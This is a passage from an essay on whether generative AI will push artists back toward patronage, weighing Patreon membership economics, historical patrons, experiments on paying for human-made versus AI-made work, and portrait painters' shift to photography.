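Patreon began in 2013, when the musician Jack Conte wanted a steadier income from his videos. A creator offers one or more levels of membership, each with a monthly price and benefits such as early podcast episodes, drawing tutorials or a private chat group. Members pay for an indefinite stream of work and can cancel at any time, whereas Pope's subscribers paid in advance for one book.

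Patreon keeps 10% of what new creators earn, and 8% or 12% of what many older accounts earn. Card processing in the United States costs another 2.9% plus 30 cents for each payment above $3, or 5% plus 10 cents for smaller ones. The company says that creators have earned more than $10 billion since it started.

The table shows how many members a creator needs to earn $61,000 a year, roughly the median for full-time American workers in 2023.

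| Monthly price | Creator keeps | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $2.45 | about 2,070 |
| $5 | $4.06 | about 1,250 |
| $10 | $8.41 | about 600 |

These figures exclude the creator's own costs, tax and health insurance. A British writer would need only about 190 members at $5 a month to match the £7,000 a year the median writer earned before generative AI. Around 350 members at €5 a month would replace the Irish payment.

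In 2017 the journalist Brent Knepper reported in The Outline that only 2% of the Patreon creators who published their earnings made more than the American minimum wage, then about $1,160 a month. The figure is old, and many of the other 98% were probably hobbyists who didn't expect a full income.

There is no reason to expect earnings to have become more equal. A podcaster can send the same episode to 100 members or 10,000 at almost no extra cost, so one popular podcaster can serve an audience that might otherwise have supported dozens. This is Rosen's explanation of superstars, and it applies much more to Patreon than to a Renaissance court, because a court painter like Mantegna could not have worked full-time for ten princes. Benefits that take up the creator's time, such as personal feedback on a member's drawings, spread the money more widely because each creator can sell only a few.

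### Self-promotion and dependence

Patreon members usually come from a free audience on YouTube, Instagram or a podcast app. If 2% of an illustrator's followers pay $5 a month, she needs about 62,000 followers to reach the 1,250 members in the table. If 5% of members cancel each month, she must find about 60 new ones a month to keep her income level. Posting, answering messages and thinking up benefits also take time she could spend drawing. The Irish payment, by contrast, gave artists 11 more hours a week for their art.

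Defenders of membership answer that every way of selling art involves promotion. Pope ran his own subscription, and illustrators without agents spend many unpaid hours looking for commissions. A member who stays for three years needs persuading only once. Some creators also enjoy the contact with fans, though a shy novelist may dislike it more than copywriting.

The objection that creators depend on Patreon is harder to answer. In December 2017 the company announced that it would charge fans a fee on each pledge, which would have raised a $1 pledge to $1.38. It dropped the plan within about a week, but many fans had already cancelled, so creators lost members because of a decision they had no part in. Apple also takes up to 30% of memberships that fans buy inside Patreon's iPhone app. A creator can be left with about $3 from a $5 membership unless she charges more there.

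Creators have some protection because they can download their members' email addresses and invite them to another service. They would lose some members in the move, since each would have to enter their card details again. A creator with 1,250 members loses less than 0.1% of her income when one leaves, whereas Vermeer could have lost nearly half his sales if one buyer had left.

AI-generated work threatens these incomes less directly than it threatens royalties from a shared pool. A fan's $5 goes to the creator that fan chose, so new AI accounts reduce an illustrator's income only if they attract her members or people who would have become members. Losing potential members is the more serious risk. On Pixiv, new bookmarks on human illustrations fell by about 30% after AI images arrived, and people who never notice an artist do not subscribe to her. Pixiv's own membership service, Fanbox, banned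 work made entirely or mostly with AI in May 2023. That keeps AI accounts from collecting subscriptions there, but they can still compete for attention on the main site, where most fans first find an artist.

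## The claim that AI will return artists to patronage

In its strongest form, the claim is that generative models can copy a style or fill a routine order for almost nothing, so soon nobody will be able to live on selling copies or routine commissions. Artists can still sell their presence, their name and a relationship with their supporters, because a model cannot supply these. They will therefore depend on people who pay for the artist, as Lodovico Gonzaga paid for Mantegna.

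Many people accept this view of what buyers want, though few call it patronage. Alex Imas, who helps run an arts programme at the University of Chicago's business school, argues for it in *Someday we will all be artists*. After discovering the band Geese, he read everything he could about its members, and the songs came to mean more to him. He accepts that a model may one day make an album as good as Taylor Swift's *Midnights*, but doubts that anyone would pay $6,500 to see it performed without her.

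Imas also expects more money to reach artists, because as machines make ordinary goods cheaper, people will have more left to spend on things whose maker matters to them. In *What Will Be Scarce?*, Velikov summarises a longer version of the argument, which holds that people want some goods partly because others cannot have them, and that this kind of demand never runs out. Velikov also mentions an art experiment by Imas and Mandel in which AI involvement eliminated the extra value people placed on exclusivity.

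The music trade has its own versions of this claim. *Fans Love the Music* (2026), a guest essay on Hypebot, calls the bond between fan and artist the one thing no computer can manufacture. Yet the Velvet Sundown gained a large audience before its creator admitted that the band was AI-generated. Listeners can evidently start following a band that does not exist, although such a band cannot earn money by performing concerts for them.

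### Music after Napster

The best precedent is the history of recorded music, which Politano describes. In 2000 an album cost about $15, and the file-sharing service Napster let people copy it for free. The record industry won its lawsuit and bankrupted Napster, but piracy continued and kept prices down. Streaming services now offer nearly all recorded music for about the same price a month. Recordings became advertisements for concerts and merchandise, which brought in a growing share of musicians' income. Jobs in live entertainment are still growing.

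Musicians did sell live performances once copies became cheap, but a concertgoer is not much like a patron. A band sells tickets to thousands of strangers, chooses its own songs and risks playing to empty seats, much as Mozart did with his subscription concerts in Vienna. Illustrators and novelists have nothing comparable to sell, since few people would pay $50 to watch someone draw or write.

Kevin Kelly, an American technology writer, proposed something closer to patronage in his 2008 essay "1,000 True Fans". A creator with 1,000 fans who each spend $100 a year takes in $100,000 and doesn't need a hit. But fans can support relatively few artists this way. In a country of 50 million adults, if one in ten spent $100 a year on artists, the $500 million total would give 10,000 artists $50,000 each. That is 0.2 artists per thousand adults, compared with about 0.8 per thousand inhabitants in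 Florence in the 1470s.

The real number would be lower, because fans tend to choose the same artists, as Patreon's very unequal earnings suggest. The University of Sussex's *Subscription platforms proving vital for musicians affected by streaming and copyright theft* gives a more hopeful account and describes interviews with musicians and visual artists about earning money from subscribers. Such interviews can show how the arrangement works, but not how many artists tried it and gave up.

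Record companies want a share of this money too. Techdirt's *Industry Begins Embracing True Fans, Super Fans, Core Fans* (2025) quotes the head of Universal Music on the company's "superfan" strategy, which includes collectibles and an investment in live-video shopping. A singer's share of what her fans spend on these things depends on her contract.

### What patrons wanted

Historical patronage is a poor model for a whole profession because it supported so few people well. Mantegna's salary was unusual even among the great painters of his century, and the Esterházys refused to raise the pay of the man who copied out Haydn's music. Even famous artists could have trouble getting paid. Martinez notes in *On Benvenuto Cellini, Tech-Bro Patronage, and AI* that much of the autobiography of Cellini, a sixteenth-century goldsmith and sculptor, describes him chasing patrons for money they owed him.

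Patrons also paid for skilled work that a model can now imitate. Some kept an artist because they had no other way to get a steady supply of competent work. Mantegna designed a flask for the Gonzagas, and Haydn supplied Prince Nicolaus Esterházy with trios for the baryton, which the prince played. Someone with the same hobby today could use a model to generate a new trio every evening.

Other patrons had aims that a cheap substitute would have defeated. Giovanni Rucellai, for example, paid for churches partly to be remembered. Imas's argument about exclusivity fits these patrons well, and rich people with similar motives will probably keep buying from human artists.

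Such patronage would mostly help artists whose names other rich people recognise. In a July 2026 article for Art Basel, Anny Shaw expects buyers to care even more about scarcity, authorship and reputation as AI images multiply. She also warns that the money may go to a few technology companies and a handful of famous artists. A reader commenting on Imas's essay made a similar objection, that when anyone can produce technically good work, skill no longer distinguishes one artist from another, so more people make art and fewer have lasting careers.

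### Paying the AI company instead

Words Deferred's *AI Art is Inverted Patronage* compares people who use image generators to patrons. It imagines a homeowner who orders twenty paintings from a friend, describes what each should show and asks for a few changes. The homeowner is a patron, and nobody would call him the artist. Someone who types descriptions into an image generator does the same thing, but pays an AI company and its investors.

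An illustrator receives about $8.41 of the $10 a fan pays her each month through Patreon, while the artists whose pictures trained an image generator usually receive nothing when someone spends the same $10 on it.

How much income artists lose this way depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Most people who generate a birthday card would never have hired an illustrator, and the Chinese art site where prices halved gained many new customers. The comparison with patronage is strongest for regular clients, such as a magazine that has replaced its illustrators with an AI subscription.

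Some critics doubt that dealing directly with fans will make artists independent. McGlynn (2026), in *How Artists and Fans Became Powerless*, argues that the internet was supposed to make musicians independent but left them dependent on platforms they did not own. McLennan (2026), in *Lessons about Value and AI from the Digital Revolution*, holds that the owners of digital technology moved the value of culture elsewhere while people in the arts worried about piracy. Patreon's abandoned fee increase of 2017 is a small example of artists' dependence on platforms.

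### Whether people pay more for human-made work

In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they were willing to pay more for creative work made by a human. But none of them had to pay, and some may have said yes because it sounds generous.

Labels also change people's opinions of the same work. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations. In a pretest, people generally couldn't tell them apart. Participants valued images labelled as human-made more highly. According to *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, they valued work less even when the label said that AI had only assisted a human artist, which is a disadvantage for illustrators who use it for sketches.

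Experiments with real money give a different result. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. They told half of their 654 participants that ChatGPT had written it and let the others believe it was Brown's. They stopped the story halfway through and asked each participant how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the end.

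Participants who thought a machine had written the story rated it clearly lower, by 0.28 standard deviations. Yet the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents (about 1%), and their typing times by about 2%. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them the label had no significant effect on payment.

The experiment might have missed a small effect. In Abel and Johnson's data, a one-standard-deviation rise in a reader's rating was associated with an extra 4.8 cents, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations would predict about 1.3 cents less, which is hard to detect in a sample of that size. Readers were also already halfway through the story, and some might never have started one by ChatGPT.

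In *Creative destruction* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann built a small market for computer games, with 1,025 American participants across three studies. Human designers improved a simple game by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For the rival version, a language model wrote the same agent a single set of instructions, with no human involved. Consumers then stated what they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the simple one, under rules that rewarded honest answers.

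In the first study, consumers offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI alone and 37 cents for those with a human designer. Games by 180 people with creative jobs, including game developers and graphic designers, also did worse than the AI's. Consumers could not tell the two kinds apart. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for AI-only games when they did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance.

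These results are strong evidence against the idea that the words "human-made" alone will sell a product. They are weaker evidence against Imas's claim, which is about artists whose story the buyer knows. The game designers were anonymous, and an AI had written the code for their games too. The short-story experiment comes closer to testing Imas's claim, because Brown is a real author and participants read a short biography of him. But most of them had probably never heard of Brown, whereas a Taylor Swift fan has often followed her for years.

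Charging a premium for human work also becomes harder as models improve. If players who don't know a game's origin value an AI-only game at 7 cents more than a human-designed one, a preference for human designers must be worth 7 cents to offset the difference, and more to make up for the AI's lower cost.

Buyers who cannot tell human art from AI art must also be able to trust the label. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test in which 11,123 blog readers judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People called their own favourite picture human 76.6% of the time, while other respondents called the same pictures human 54.6% of the time. Even among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47% of favourites were AI-made, and many of the people who chose them believed that a human had made them.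 Without labels, such buyers would have paid a premium for human art to sellers of AI art.

The law offers limited help. According to Shaw, the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to put machine-readable markers in synthetic images, but galleries and auction houses have to disclose only works that meet the Act's definition of a deepfake.

### Portrait painters and the camera

Optimists often point to photography. Imas argues that after 1839 the camera took over the job of copying appearances faithfully and pushed painters towards what it could not do, beginning with Impressionism. He acknowledges that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods. By the 1850s Parisian studios were producing thousands of photographic portraits a year.

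Painters of miniatures were especially vulnerable to photography. A miniature was a tiny portrait, often in watercolour on ivory, that people kept in a case or wore as jewellery. Owners usually cared much more about the sitter than the painter, so a photograph of the same face served nearly as well.

Many portrait painters turned their studios into photography studios, according to the computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann in *When Machines Change Art*. The London miniature painter Henry Collen was taking photographic portraits for money by 1841. Others coloured photographs by hand, much as some illustrators now repair AI images. The German critic Walter Benjamin wrote in 1931 that most miniature painters had become photographers by 1840. That date is too early, because the first practical process became public in August 1839 and sitters at first had to keep still for minutes. The change more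 likely took ten to twenty years. There is much less evidence of what the painters earned afterwards or how many never found similar work.

Painters who retrained as photographers had an advantage because early photography needed a studio, chemicals and practice, so customers still had to pay somebody to take the picture. Illustrators today lack that advantage because a client can make a picture alone with an image generator. Stock-image artists also had much less time to adjust than those painters, since the number of active non-AI artists had already fallen by 16% when the site began accepting AI images.

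The later success of painting also did little for the people whom the camera displaced. Claude Monet was born after Daguerre's process became public. Hertzmann therefore separates the two periods, and finds that old roles usually shrink while the range of artistic work grows over decades. Photography did not send painters back to patrons either. The Impressionists sold mainly through dealers such as Paul Durand-Ruel, who bought many of their pictures and advanced them money.

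### Work bought for its maker and work bought for its use

The claim holds for jobs where the buyer cares who does the work. A newspaper that needs a picture of a petrol pump would not mind who made it, and neither would a producer who needs 30 seconds of cheerful guitar. A fan who has paid a favourite illustrator to draw her dog would feel cheated if someone else drew it.

Working in person is not enough to put a job in the second group. Cinema musicians performed live every night, but the audience had come for the film. According to Hertzmann, 20,000 of these musicians lost their jobs within a few years of the first film with a soundtrack, in 1927.

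Many artists do both kinds of work and use one to pay for the other. The hypothetical novelist earns £5,000 a year from books, whose readers care that she wrote them, and £12,000 from copywriting for clients who don't care who writes their brochures. To replace the copywriting income with memberships at $5 a month, she would need about 320 members. If she earns 80p a copy, her £5,000 comes from about 6,250 paperbacks, so roughly one buyer in twenty would have to subscribe.
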